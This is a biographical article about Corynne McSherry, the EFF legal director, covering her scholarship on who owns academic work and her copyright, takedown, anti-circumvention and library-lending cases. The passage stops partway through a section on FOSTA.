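# Corynne McSherry: from intellectual property scholar to legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation

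## Doctoral research, law school and private practice, to 2005

Corynne McSherry is an American lawyer and the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a member-supported digital civil liberties organisation in San Francisco that litigates, lobbies and publishes. Mitch Kapor, John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow founded it in 1990, and it had about 125 staff in 2025. McSherry specialises in copyright, online speech and open access to research. Her EFF staff biography, *Corynne McSherry*, also lists generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video. Developers train these models on copies of very large collections of existing works, often without asking, and many of the resulting lawsuits depend on fair use, the US rule that some copying without permission is lawful. McSherry had worked on fair use for nearly two decades before she began signing briefs about AI. Her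 first book, on who owns what professors produce, had already dealt with the related problem of what happens to shared knowledge when the people who contribute to it start to claim their parts as property.

### Education

McSherry holds a BA from the University of California at Santa Cruz, a PhD in communication from the University of California at San Diego and a law degree (JD) from Stanford. EFF's biography gives no years for these degrees. Stanford Magazine's *Of Professors and Property* (2002) described her that spring as a third-year law student. An American law degree normally takes three years, so she probably entered Stanford in 1999 and graduated in 2002. According to the magazine, she wrote her book as a first-year law student by refining her dissertation, which suggests that she had finished the dissertation by about 1999 or 2000.

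### *Who Owns Academic Work?*

Harvard University Press published McSherry's *Who owns academic work?* in 2001, while she was still at Stanford. Universities and professors were then fighting over who held the copyright in lectures and course websites. Companies were posting students' lecture notes online, and universities were spending heavily on patent suits. McSherry thought the parties to these disputes had failed to ask first whether anyone should own academic work at all.

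She made the case most plainly in an interview for the Chronicle of Higher Education, Young's *Law Student Warns That Professors' Quest for Rights to Lectures Could Backfire* (2001). She told Young that universities run on an idea of gift exchange, in which professors make what they know freely available, whereas intellectual property law exists to protect the exchange of commodities. A professor who uses the language of that law to defend a lecture also takes on its assumptions, which makes it hard to keep calling the lecture a gift.

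An American employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. Professors are arguably employees like any others, but by a custom known as the academic or teacher exception they keep their copyrights, on the reasoning that a university able to control the circulation of scholarship would threaten academic freedom. The exception therefore depends on professors being a special kind of employee. McSherry argued that when professors go to court to assert property in their courses, they look more like ordinary authors and workers, which weakens their claim to own the copyright in any of their work.

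Congress has never made clear whether the exception survived the Copyright Act of 1976, and few courts have taken up the question. Professors therefore depend largely on their universities' policies, which still generally name the professor as the owner. If assertive professors have been undermining the exception, they have not yet lost their copyrights as a result, so that part of McSherry's argument is better read as a warning about where the reasoning could lead than as a forecast.

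Asked directly in the interview, McSherry said, "I wouldn't say that academic freedom is at risk." She expected its meaning to change as people came to confuse a civil right to teach and publish with a property right in the product. Her answer was more cautious than the interview's headline and Young's introduction, which described professors as chipping away at the notion of academic freedom.

She drew on legal cases, history and interviews with more than 100 tenured professors, recent PhDs and graduate students. Stanford Magazine reported that many of the professors liked the idea of spelling out rights and signing contracts. They could see their traditional prerogatives disappearing, and ownership offered them, in her words, "a kind of comfort". She reported this openly, though it was an awkward finding for a book that laments the spread of property. It meant that the pressure came from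 professors as well as from university administrators and companies. Scientists she described to Young were less settled. They had learned to look out for patentable inventions in their daily work, but some felt that patenting a discovery cut it off from the community of science. Such interviews are good evidence of how academics talk about ownership, but they cannot establish whether academics had begun to share less.

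One dispute runs through the book. Anthony Smith, then president of Magdalen College, Oxford, recounted it in his Times Higher Education review, *Is a lecture a gift to the world from a professor?* (2002). The dispute began in 1993 in a biochemistry laboratory at UC San Diego, McSherry's own university, where the head of the laboratory had given a project to a postdoctoral researcher, Huguette Pelletier. A woman with a key to the laboratory was married to the manager of a company that, unknown to the others, was working on the same problem. When the company moved to publish first, Pelletier sued it for misappropriating trade secrets. She won token damages in 2000.

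To win, Pelletier had to describe her science in terms that fitted the law. The law does not treat a fact of nature as anyone's creation, so she argued that her data were the product of "intellectual inspiration" and not facts that anyone could find. She had to show that the project was hers because her mentor had given it to her. She also had to present the laboratory as a place of business, with confidences, verbal contracts, and proprietary charts and procedures. She claimed an interest in her reputation, the integrity of the research, and the data she needed to support it. McSherry analysed the case using "boundary objects", a term from the sociology of science for things that several communities share but understand differently. Pelletier's data fitted this description because biochemists saw them as a discovery and the court saw them as an asset.

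But property law also gave Pelletier, a junior researcher, a remedy. Smith observed that academic freedom offers a modern researcher no comparable protection. The same was true of students whose supervisors patented their ideas. *A Victory for the Student Researcher* (Grimshaw, 2001) discussed Chou v. University of Chicago, a July 2001 ruling in which a federal appeals court interpreted patent law as strictly protecting student researchers. Graduate students had complained for years that laboratory hierarchy let supervisors take credit for students' discoveries. The gift economy had not served these students especially well, and anyone defending it has to explain what they should rely on instead of a lawsuit.

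McSherry argued in *Who Owns Academic Work?* (2009) that the rush to property endangered a "working covenant" that had sustained both academic life and intellectual property law for a century and a half, according to the publisher's description of the electronic edition. The first two of the book's five chapters are "Building an Epistemic Regime" and "An Uncommon Controversy". The third, "'University Lectures Are Sui Generis'", takes its title from Williams v. Weisser, a 1969 California decision in favour of a professor whose lecture notes a company was selling. The fourth, "Metes and Bounds", appears to be about patents, since patent lawyers use that surveyor's phrase for the limits of an invention. The last chapter is "Telling Tales Out of School".

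Property law needs universities that give their work away, probably because copyright leaves facts and ideas free for everyone and someone has to keep supplying them. Researchers who publish for credit supply many of them. If these researchers begin to treat their findings as goods to sell, later authors and inventors have less to build on.

Ikechi Mgbeoji, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, agreed with most of this in *Book Review* (2003), published in the bulletin of the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). He admitted that whether the public domain (the body of material nobody owns) is shrinking may depend on who is looking, but he thought her history of expanding intellectual property rights would convince sceptics. He criticised her for offering no solution, though he did not consider the omission fatal. Governments had cut research funding, he wrote,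 and a university that refused corporate money on corporate terms might end up with empty laboratories.

McSherry had conceded as much eighteen months earlier. When Young asked about alternatives, she said that she had thought about it a great deal and did not have one. She wanted professors to stop treating ownership as a cure, but not to give up every claim. Universities were handing teaching to part-timers because they felt unable to pay for full-time professors, and as a start she wanted faculty, perhaps through their unions, to confront that problem directly. She also wanted faculty and administrators to work out together how to keep scholarship in the public domain. These suggestions are sensible, but they do little to solve the funding problem Mgbeoji raised.

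A paperback edition of McSherry's *Who Owns Academic Work?* (2003) followed that October. The same month, Health Perspectives (2003) recommended another of her essays in a post on a blog about open access, the movement to make scholarly literature free online. The essay, which considered whether a scientific paper is a commodity or a gift, appeared in a collection on scientific authorship edited by Mario Biagioli and Peter Galison. The post also called her book prize-winning but did not name the prize.

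### Bingham McCutchen

Stanford Magazine reported that she was heading for a career in intellectual property litigation. She joined Bingham McCutchen, a large commercial law firm, but little information about her time there is public. Penguin Random House's *Corynne Mcsherry*, an author note, places her in the San Francisco office. Federation of American Scientists' *Corynne McSherry* describes her as a civil litigator, a term that covers work on almost any non-criminal lawsuit. Neither these sources nor EFF's biography mentions a case or a client. If she joined after graduating in 2002, she stayed for about three years at most, since she was at EFF by about 2005.

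### The law she went on to practise

Her work at EFF involves a handful of legal rules that come up when, for example, a parent films a child's birthday party while a pop song plays on the radio, then posts the video to a website that hosts users' clips.

Copyright protects original expression, and the parent owns the copyright in the video from the moment of filming, without registering it. The standard of originality is very low. Transnational Institute's *Abolitionist creativity* puts it slightly above the creativity needed to arrange a telephone directory in alphabetical order, and points out that even a doodle on a napkin qualifies. Facts and ideas are not protected, so anyone may report that the child turned four on Saturday, or film a birthday party of their own. But the song usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and the parent has copied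 both.

Whether that copying is lawful depends on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

No formula combines the four fair use factors. The parent wanted a record of a party and earned nothing from it, which favours fair use. A song is a creative work, and courts protect those more than factual ones, so this factor weighs against the parent. If the video picked up twenty muffled seconds, the amount used is small. The two sides would disagree most about the market. The parent would say that nobody plays a noisy birthday video instead of buying the song. The record company could reply that it sells licences for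 background music and that every free use costs it a sale. That reply is partly circular, because a fair use needs no licence, and courts have to decide which licensing markets should count.

Much also depends on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. The Supreme Court made this idea central in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The idea conflicts somewhat with another part of the statute, which gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make derivative works. Duke University Libraries' *Debating derivatives* describes these as adaptations that usually take over the whole body of a work's expression, such as a translation or the film of a novel. It discusses a complaint by the textbook publisher Cengage that the software company Kno had created derivative works by adding links, quizzes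 and a note-taking journal to Cengage's books. A film of a novel adds much that is new but still needs permission, so novelty alone cannot be the test. In 2023 the Supreme Court put more weight on purpose when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over the licensing of a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph.

Few disputes over home videos reach a judge, because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Under section 512, a website can avoid paying damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material when a rightsholder sends a takedown notice. A parent who posted a video can send a counter-notice, and the site may then restore the video after ten to fourteen business days unless the rightsholder sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice is liable for the harm. Still,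 a site loses almost nothing by removing one birthday video and risks a lawsuit by leaving it up, so a weak notice can be as effective as a strong one.

Section 1201 of the same Act, the anti-circumvention rule, forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. If the parent wants to add ten seconds of a favourite cartoon from an encrypted disc, the clip might well be fair use, but breaking the encryption to get it can itself be illegal. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, but they don't cover the tools people need to use them. The rule affected researchers early on. The online magazine Mindjack described how FBI agents arrested a Russian programmer after a lecture on defeating an encryption scheme, and how threats under the DMCA kept a Princeton computer scientist from presenting a paper on a similar subject.

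Section 230, enacted in 1996, covers everything else users post. If a guest writes a defamatory comment under the video, the person defamed can sue the guest but generally not the website, because the statute bars courts from treating the site as the publisher of someone else's words. It also protects sites that remove material they find objectionable. It does not apply to intellectual property claims, so a website handles a complaint about the song through the takedown system instead.

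EFF could enter a dispute over the video by representing the parent or by filing an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Such briefs usually describe how a ruling would affect people not involved in the case, and judges are free to ignore them. A lawyer who signs one argues for the organisation that files it, so McSherry's signature on an EFF brief is good evidence of what she was prepared to argue in court but weaker evidence of her private views.

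## Staff attorney and intellectual property director at EFF, 2005 to 2015

McSherry joined EFF, which then had 26 employees, as a staff attorney in August 2005, according to EFF's *Press Releases* (2005). EFF listed her specialities as intellectual property and contracts. It announced her appointment as intellectual property director on 20 December 2010, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Names Intellectual Property Team* (2010). The new team included a former Yahoo copyright lawyer and an attorney who handled patents. McSherry worked mainly on fair use and free speech.

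### Sony BMG's copy-protected CDs

One of her first cases concerned Sony BMG, a major record company that had put a copy-protection program, either XCP or MediaMax, on some of its music CDs. EFF's *Customers to Get Clean CDs and Extra Downloads Because of Flawed Copy-Protection* described how the programs installed files on Windows computers without telling the owner, hid some of those files, and reported back to the company on how the customer used the computer. The files also left the computer open to attack. Security researchers compared XCP to a rootkit, a program that conceals its own presence.

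SC Media reported that Sony at first defended the software as a way to prevent piracy and later apologised. The dispute was over what Sony BMG owed buyers for altering their computers without telling them.

EFF filed its suit with several law firms, but other customers had sued too. In December 2005 a federal court in New York combined about ten class actions and put two other firms in charge, according to InformationWeek's *Sony BMG Rootkit Settlement Proposal Submitted To Court*. McSherry was therefore one of many lawyers for the plaintiffs. When the judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement, McSherry said the next task was to make sure millions of buyers knew what they could claim.

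The judge gave final approval to the Sony BMG settlement on 22 May 2006. Buyers of XCP discs could exchange them for clean copies and choose either three album downloads or one download and $7.50 in cash, according to CDRinfo's *Customers Get Compensation for Sony Rootkit CDs*. Sony BMG also agreed to stop making discs with either program. Each buyer got little, but the company eventually dropped copy protection from all the CDs it sold in the United States, according to EFF's *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement*.

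### The Yes Men and Lawrence Lessig

In October 2009 a member of the Yes Men, activists who impersonate organisations they oppose, held a press conference posing as a spokesman for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby. He announced that the Chamber now supported climate legislation. A real Chamber representative rushed in before he had finished, but the hoax briefly fooled several news outlets, including Reuters.

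The Chamber first sent a takedown notice to the company that supplied the Yes Men's web host with its internet connection. The notice led to a temporary shutdown of the parody website and hundreds of other sites, according to EFF. The Chamber then sued, replacing its copyright claim with trademark infringement, false advertising and several related claims, according to the Digital Media Law Project. McSherry was one of the defence lawyers, who came from EFF and the firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In January 2010 they asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the Chamber was using trademark law to punish political speech.

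The Chamber argued that the parody had confused people and that the Yes Men had staged it to promote a film, as MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Drops Lawsuit Against Parodists* reported. The claim of confusion had some basis, since professional reporters had believed the announcement. The film probably mattered to the Chamber because trademark law is mainly about commerce. No judge decided the question. The Chamber withdrew the suit in June 2013 but kept the right to file it again, according to Climate Case Chart's *Chamber of Commerce of United States v. Servin*.

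That same month someone posted to YouTube a lecture given in Seoul in 2010 by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and well-known critic of the copyright system. To illustrate how people communicate online, Lessig had shown clips from amateur videos of people dancing to "Lisztomania", a song by the band Phoenix. Liberation Music, a Melbourne label that claimed rights in the song, sent a takedown notice. Lessig sent a counter-notice claiming fair use, but withdrew it when the label threatened to sue him, according to EFF.

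Lessig then sued the label in Massachusetts, represented by lawyers from EFF and the law firm Jones Day, including McSherry. Managing IP's *Lessig challenges DMCA takedown notice* reported that he wanted a declaration that the clips were fair use, an injunction and damages. TorrentFreak's *Lawrence Lessig Wins Damages For Bogus YouTube Takedown* reported that the label settled in February 2014 and admitted that the lecture was fair use under American law and fair dealing, the Australian equivalent. Fordham IPLJ (2014) reported that the label paid an undisclosed sum towards EFF's work on open access and stopped relying on a purely automatic takedown system.

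Lessig had an unusually good case, since he was teaching and knew the law better than almost any other YouTube user. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit made him withdraw his counter-notice.

### Mass suits over file sharing

On 14 April 2014, McSherry argued before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in a case brought by AF Holdings. The company, which claimed the copyright in a pornographic film, had sued more than 1,000 unnamed people together in Washington, saying they had shared the film through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. It subpoenaed their internet providers for their names. EFF called the law firm behind the suit, Prenda Law, a notorious copyright troll. Such firms sue many people at once to collect settlements, and many people will pay to keep their names out of a lawsuit about pornography, whether or not they downloaded anything.

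The providers refused to hand over the names, arguing that identifying customers was an undue burden because AF Holdings had not shown that a Washington court had any power over them. According to EFF, only 20 of the internet addresses were associated with the city, which the providers told the court was easy to discover. AF Holdings answered that the other customers might still live there or have downloaded the film there. A copyright owner cannot sue an anonymous downloader without first getting a name, but that doesn't explain why it would choose a court with so little connection to the people it was suing.

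The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *AF Holdings, LLC v. Does 1-1058* (2014) lists McSherry as arguing for EFF and other amici, including the American Civil Liberties Union. The internet providers had their own advocate. The amici were concerned that the providers' customers would have to defend themselves far from home alongside hundreds of strangers. On 27 May the court ruled that AF Holdings could not demand customers' names in bulk without a good-faith basis for pursuing them in Washington. McSherry called the decision "a crucial victory" in a statement from EFF. It bound only courts in Washington, but her colleague Mitch Stoltz told the Daily Dot that he expected judges elsewhere to look to it because no other appeals court had directly addressed the same questions. By the Daily Dot's count, copyright trolls had pursued more than 200,000 people in three years.

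### Lenz v. Universal

McSherry's best-known case began in February 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two young children in the family kitchen. Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" was playing, and her toddler bobbed up and down to it. Universal Music's publishing arm enforced Prince's copyrights and had assigned a legal assistant to search YouTube for his songs every day. The assistant looked for videos in which a song was recognisable and was either the focus or a significant portion of the video, and he left out those with a second or less of music. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music*.

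Universal put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200 to be removed, and YouTube took it down in early June. Her first counter-notice failed because she had not properly stated that she was making it under penalty of perjury. She found pro bono lawyers, sent a second one, and got the video back in mid-July. On 24 July she sued Universal under section 512(f), the part of the DMCA that makes people liable for knowingly false notices.

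A takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that the copyright owner, its agent "or the law" has not authorised the use. Lenz's lawyers argued that the law authorises fair use, so Universal could not honestly make that statement without considering fair use. Universal replied that fair use only excuses an infringement after the fact. In its appeal brief, Universal Music (2014) also argued that its review would have satisfied any duty to consider fair use. The district court refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, and both appealed.

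McSherry argued the appeal on 7 July 2015, three months after she had become legal director. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that September. All three judges agreed that a rightsholder must consider fair use before sending a notice, because under the Copyright Act a fair use "is not an infringement". No federal appeals court had decided that question before. The judges also held that Lenz could seek nominal damages, a token award, without showing that she had lost money. In a press release quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A dancing baby redefines DMCA orders*, McSherry welcomed the ruling as a message that copyright law "does not authorize thoughtless censorship of lawful speech".

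But two of the three judges also made the duty hard to enforce. They followed their court's 2004 decision in Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America, under which good faith depends on what the sender actually believed. A rightsholder is liable for damages if it ignores fair use, but not if it considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion, even an unreasonable one. A sender can't avoid liability by claiming a belief that the evidence contradicts, but the user has to find that evidence, and the sender holds most of it. Lenz could go to trial only on whether Universal's search for prominent uses of Prince's songs had been enough to form a belief about fair use.

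Lenz could have avoided part of this problem by proving that Universal was wilfully blind, which required evidence that it thought the video was very probably fair use and deliberately avoided finding out. She had no such evidence, and it is hard to see how she could have had any, since Universal had not instructed its reviewer to consider fair use.

Judge Milan Smith dissented on this point. He would have ruled for Lenz without a trial, because a company that knows it has not considered fair use also knows it has no basis for denying fair use. He thought the majority's reading left section 512(f) "toothless against frivolous takedown notices". McSherry later made a similar complaint in an EFF post, *After More Than a Decade of Litigation* (2018), calling the result "virtually incoherent" because a rightsholder that never learns the four fair use factors cannot be liable for applying them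 carelessly. Her reasoning is convincing as a criticism of the policy, but Congress wrote that a misrepresentation must be knowing, and it could have required reasonable care instead.

The judges amended their opinion in March 2016. They kept the duty to consider fair use but removed a statement that failing to do so was enough to raise a question for trial, according to WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016). They also dropped remarks, which JD Supra had noted, about the "pressing crush" of infringing material online and the use of computers to help check for fair use.

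Both sides then petitioned the Supreme Court, with McSherry as Lenz's lead lawyer. Universal, supported by the Recording Industry Association of America, wanted to require proof of a financial loss. The Court denied Universal's petition in October 2016. Lenz wanted to require that a sender's belief be reasonable, and the Yes Men were among those who filed briefs supporting her.

In its *Brief in Opposition* (2016), Universal Music first turned to the wording of the statute, arguing that "good faith" and "belief" both describe a state of mind and that the Supreme Court had read the same phrase that way in a 1991 tax case. Universal also argued that in nearly all of Lenz's examples of abusive takedowns, the video had returned within days. The maker of a remix called *Buffy vs. Edward*, for instance, had spent three months in YouTube's own appeals process, then got his video back within 48 hours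 of sending a formal counter-notice.

Universal was right that Lenz's petition had left out these endings, and a counter-notice clearly helps a user who knows how to send one. But Lenz had waited more than a month and had needed a lawyer to get the form right. Lessig had sent one and then backed down. The people behind Lenz's examples had drawn enough attention for EFF to hear of them, so they probably did better than most.

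The Supreme Court asked the government for its opinion. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017), the Department of Justice advised against hearing the case and agreed with Universal that a sender is liable only if it knew its claim was false or was wilfully blind to that. But the Department thought the Ninth Circuit should have considered whether Universal had falsely called the video infringing, rather than whether it was truthful about its own belief. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a company could owe damages for misstating its belief about a video that did infringe.

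The Court declined Lenz's petition on 19 June 2017, and the case went back for trial, but the parties settled first. Donahue (2018) reported the settlement from court filings on 6 June 2018 in *YouTube 'Dancing Baby' Copyright Case Ends In Settlement*. No jury decided whether Universal had misrepresented anything, and no court decided whether the video was fair use, although Smith wrote in his dissent that there was "no doubt".

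Plagiarism Today's *The Non-Legacy of the Dancing Baby Case* concluded that the suit had won no major victories and had not changed the law. That understates the ruling on fair use, which settled an open question for courts in nine western states. The conclusion is more accurate about everyday takedowns, since even with free lawyers and almost eleven years, Lenz never got a finding that Universal had broken the law. McSherry wrote that the case had helped to improve Universal's takedown procedures but did not say how. AmLaw, a legal trade publisher, named her "Litigator of the Week" for her work on the case, according to a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

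### Campaigns and testimony

While the courts considered what senders of improper takedown notices should have to pay, McSherry tried to embarrass them publicly. In 2010 EFF credited her with "spearheading" the Takedown Hall of Shame, a campaign that publicised demands EFF considered abusive. In October 2014 she wrote a blog post titled "For Shame" about Gannett, a newspaper publisher that had used a takedown notice against a video of a politician's uncomfortable interview. Gannett withdrew the notice, and the video was back three days after its removal. Universal's lawyers later cited her post to the Supreme Court as evidence that the takedown system corrected itself.

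The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a House bill of October 2011, would have gone much further than takedown notices. It would have allowed courts to order American internet providers to block foreign websites devoted to infringement, and search engines to stop linking to them. Payment companies and advertisers would also have had to stop doing business with those sites. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bill. They argued that such sites took American customers' money while operating beyond the reach of American courts, so the only practical remedy was to act against the American companies that served them. Opponents answered that blocking a whole site would also suppress lawful material on it, and that interfering with the internet's address system would make it less secure.

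Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark on 18 January 2012 to protest SOPA, and congressional leaders shelved the bill two days later. The ITIF biography of McSherry includes SOPA's defeat in the copyright work she led. She led EFF's part in the campaign, which had many other leaders and involved Google, Wikipedia and millions of calls and emails to Congress.

EFF also credited her with leading its fight for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not favour sites that pay them. A court struck down the main federal rules in January 2014. Providers argued that strict new rules would discourage investment in their networks, while supporters feared that without rules, providers could slow down competitors' traffic. The Federal Communications Commission adopted stronger rules in February 2015 and repealed them in 2017. It tried to restore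 them in 2024, but an appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the agency lacked the authority.

Her most detailed policy work from these years is her testimony to a House subcommittee on 17 September 2014 about section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule. In her written statement, *Testimony of Corynne McSherry* (2014), she argued that companies were using a law against piracy to control products that had little to do with piracy. The printer maker Lexmark had added an authentication routine to its toner cartridges, then used section 1201 against a company whose chips let refilled cartridges work. A maker of garage door openers had sued a competitor over a cheaper remote control. Both manufacturers eventually lost in court, which suggests that judges were already limiting such uses, but McSherry noted that the chip maker had needed 19 months of expensive litigation to win, with its product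 off the market in the meantime.

She cited the Sony BMG discs again as an example of harm to security research. A group at Princeton had found flaws in the discs' software but delayed publishing for several weeks while lawyers checked whether the research had violated the DMCA. Millions of customers remained exposed until another researcher, apparently unaware of the legal risk, announced the problem.

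Congress had expected the exemptions granted every three years to prevent this kind of harm. McSherry described a process that put the burden of proof on applicants and made them start again each time. Officials refused every request concerning DVDs in 2000 and 2003. Film professors got a narrow exemption in 2006. When EFF and others asked for more in 2009, the film industry suggested that people could point a camcorder at a television screen instead. Makers of non-commercial remix videos won an exemption in 2010, but like all the others, it did not cover the tools.

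McSherry asked Congress to repeal section 1201 or, failing that, to apply it only to people who break digital locks, or distribute tools for breaking them, in order to help infringement. Christian Genetski of the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, defended the law at the same hearing. He argued, judging by notes from the law professor Tushnet (2014), that an exception for lawful uses would embolden pirates. Officials had recently refused an exemption for game consoles because modifying one lawfully required the same steps that pirates overwhelmingly used. The Copyright Alliance (2017), a rightsholders' group, later added that digital locks encourage owners to release their work online in new formats. Breaking a lock may not itself infringe copyright, but it can release perfect copies that do.

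Genetski's point about consoles is a serious problem for McSherry's proposal, because the seller of an unlocking tool can always say it is for lawful users. She answered the general argument by saying that the locks did not work. Pirates had broken DVD encryption almost immediately, and films appeared on unauthorised sites within days of release. Shops were selling large amounts of music without locks. She also mentioned Netflix and Spotify, which she thought had succeeded because they were convenient. These are weaker examples, because both use digital locks to stop subscribers from keeping what they have rented.

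Representative Ted Deutch challenged McSherry on whether the law's harms outweighed its benefits, pointing to Genetski's account of what locks had done for games. Disruptive Competition Project's *Hearing on Section 1201 of the DMCA*, a post on a technology industry blog, objected that locks might support a business without section 1201. Neither witness could settle whether they would. McSherry showed that piracy had continued under the law, but not how much there would have been without it. Genetski said that a legal rule sets an expectation of how people should behave, but offered no evidence that it had reduced copying.

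Congress had passed a temporary measure that summer to let people unlock their mobile phones. Congress did not repeal section 1201 or pass the Unlocking Technology Act, which McSherry supported, and EFF asked for exemptions again that autumn.

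## Legal director: public access, libraries and online speech, 2015 to 2026

EFF announced on 5 November 2014 that McSherry would be its next legal director (Weiss, 2014, *Cindy Cohn to Take the Helm of EFF Digital Rights Group*). She took over in April 2015 from Cindy Cohn, who had been legal director since 2000 and was becoming executive director. EFF then had about 60 staff. McSherry also continued to lead the intellectual property team, according to EFF. David Greene became civil liberties director, and Kurt Opsahl became general counsel, a job Cohn had also once held.

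As legal director, McSherry became responsible for EFF's litigation, including work far outside copyright, such as the lawsuits over National Security Agency surveillance that Cohn had led. Other lawyers argue most of EFF's cases. In the major cases that name McSherry as counsel, she usually shared the work with EFF colleagues and an outside firm.

Cohn ran EFF for eleven years. Nicole Ozer, founder of the technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, succeeded her on 1 June 2026, and Cohn said goodbye in *Onward, Friends* on 16 June (Cohn, 2026). EFF's announcement of Ozer's appointment mentioned no change to McSherry's job, and its undated staff page lists McSherry as legal director.

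### Technical standards that become law

Many American safety rules begin as technical standards written by private organisations such as the National Fire Protection Association. A government makes a standard binding by naming it in a regulation, usually without reprinting the text. An electrician can therefore break the law by not following a document that a private group owns and sells. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit run by the open-government campaigner Carl Malamud, posted hundreds of these standards online for anyone to read. In 2013 the National Fire Protection Association, the American Society for Testing and Materials and a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers sued it for copyright infringement. EFF lists Public.Resource.Org among the clients McSherry has represented.

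The standards bodies argued that they funded their work by selling copies, and that nobody would buy what Malamud gave away. They also let people read many of the standards for free on their websites, but not download or print them. Public.Resource.Org answered that people need to copy, search and share the law as well as read it.

The district court first ruled for the standards bodies, rejecting fair use and permanently barring Public.Resource.Org from using ten standards without permission (Justia, *American Society for Testing v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc*, 2018). The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in 2018 and asked for more facts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2023), the district court then reviewed each work and found that posting a standard was fair use if a government had adopted it and infringement if not.

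The standards bodies appealed, and in September 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled against them, holding that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law is fair use. Public.Resource.Org posted the standards to tell people what the law required, a different purpose from setting good industry practice, which was why the standards bodies wrote them. Public.Resource.Org had copied whole standards, but governments had made whole standards binding. The judges found the effect on the market harder to assess. Free copies could replace paid ones, yet after fifteen years of Malamud's postings the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing that they had lost money. They also revise their standards often, so the version in a regulation may be one that engineers no longer want to buy.

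In *ASTM v. PRO* (2023), Authors Alliance, a writers' group that had filed a brief supporting Public.Resource.Org, expected the ruling to matter for fair use well beyond access to the law. The ruling may do so, but its reasoning depends heavily on the documents being law. The court did not excuse commercial copying or decide whether a standard loses its copyright when a government adopts it.

### The Internet Archive's scanned books

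The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco, scanned printed books and lent the scans online. It followed a practice called controlled digital lending, in which a library stores the printed book and lends one scan for each copy it owns, with technical locks that stop borrowers from keeping the file. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed libraries, the Archive suspended that limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow a book at once. Stempel (2024), in *Major Book Publishers Defeat Internet Archive Appeal Over Digital Scanning*, reported that the Archive ended the expansion on 16 June, two weeks after the publishers sued.

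Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued over 127 books, challenging both the Archive's ordinary lending and its emergency programme. The Archive argued that a library needs no permission to lend a book it has bought, and that lending a scan in place of the book made no important difference. The publishers replied that the right to lend a book does not include the right to copy it. They already licensed e-books to libraries, which often had to renew the licences, and the Archive's scans were a free substitute. The Copyright Alliance, which sides with the publishers, calls controlled digital lending a "contrived theory" in its case history, *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*.

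A federal judge in New York ruled for the publishers in March 2023 without a trial. The Southern District of New York's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2023) lists McSherry among the Archive's lawyers, along with EFF colleagues and the firm Morrison & Foerster. Joseph Gratz of that firm argued the appeal, and McSherry was on the brief, according to the Second Circuit's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024).

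The Archive lost its appeal on 4 September 2024. The three judges agreed that its lending was not commercial but still decided every fair use factor for the publishers. They reasoned that the use was not transformative, because a scan of a novel serves the same purpose as the novel, and that the Archive had copied each book in full. The Archive's experts had found no measurable loss of sales, but their studies did not persuade the judges, who thought it obvious that a free copy would replace a paid one. Judge Beth Robinson wrote that ruling for the Archive "would allow for widescale copying that deprives creators of compensation", according to MediaPost's *Internet Archive's E-Book Lending Infringes Copyright, Appeals Court Says*.

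McSherry's two clients had both copied whole works and given them away, and the evidence of lost sales was thin in both cases. The court in Washington held the thin evidence against the copyright owners, but the court in New York held it against the copier. The outcomes differed partly because the publishers had a working market in library e-books, which the Archive's scans replaced directly. The copies also served different purposes, since people read Malamud's to find out what the law required of them and read the Archive's for the same reasons they would read any book.

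A Boston College library post, *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case*, called the outlook for large-scale digital lending under fair use "bleak". The Archive removed about 500,000 books from lending and did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

### Woodhull and FOSTA

Survivors of sex trafficking had sued websites, saying that classified advertisements on the sites had helped their traffickers. Courts dismissed the suits because Section 230 protected the sites. In 2018 Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Under the act, Section 230 no longer blocks civil suits and state prosecutions over conduct that violates federal sex trafficking law. The act also made it a crime to run a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person", with a maximum sentence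 of ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

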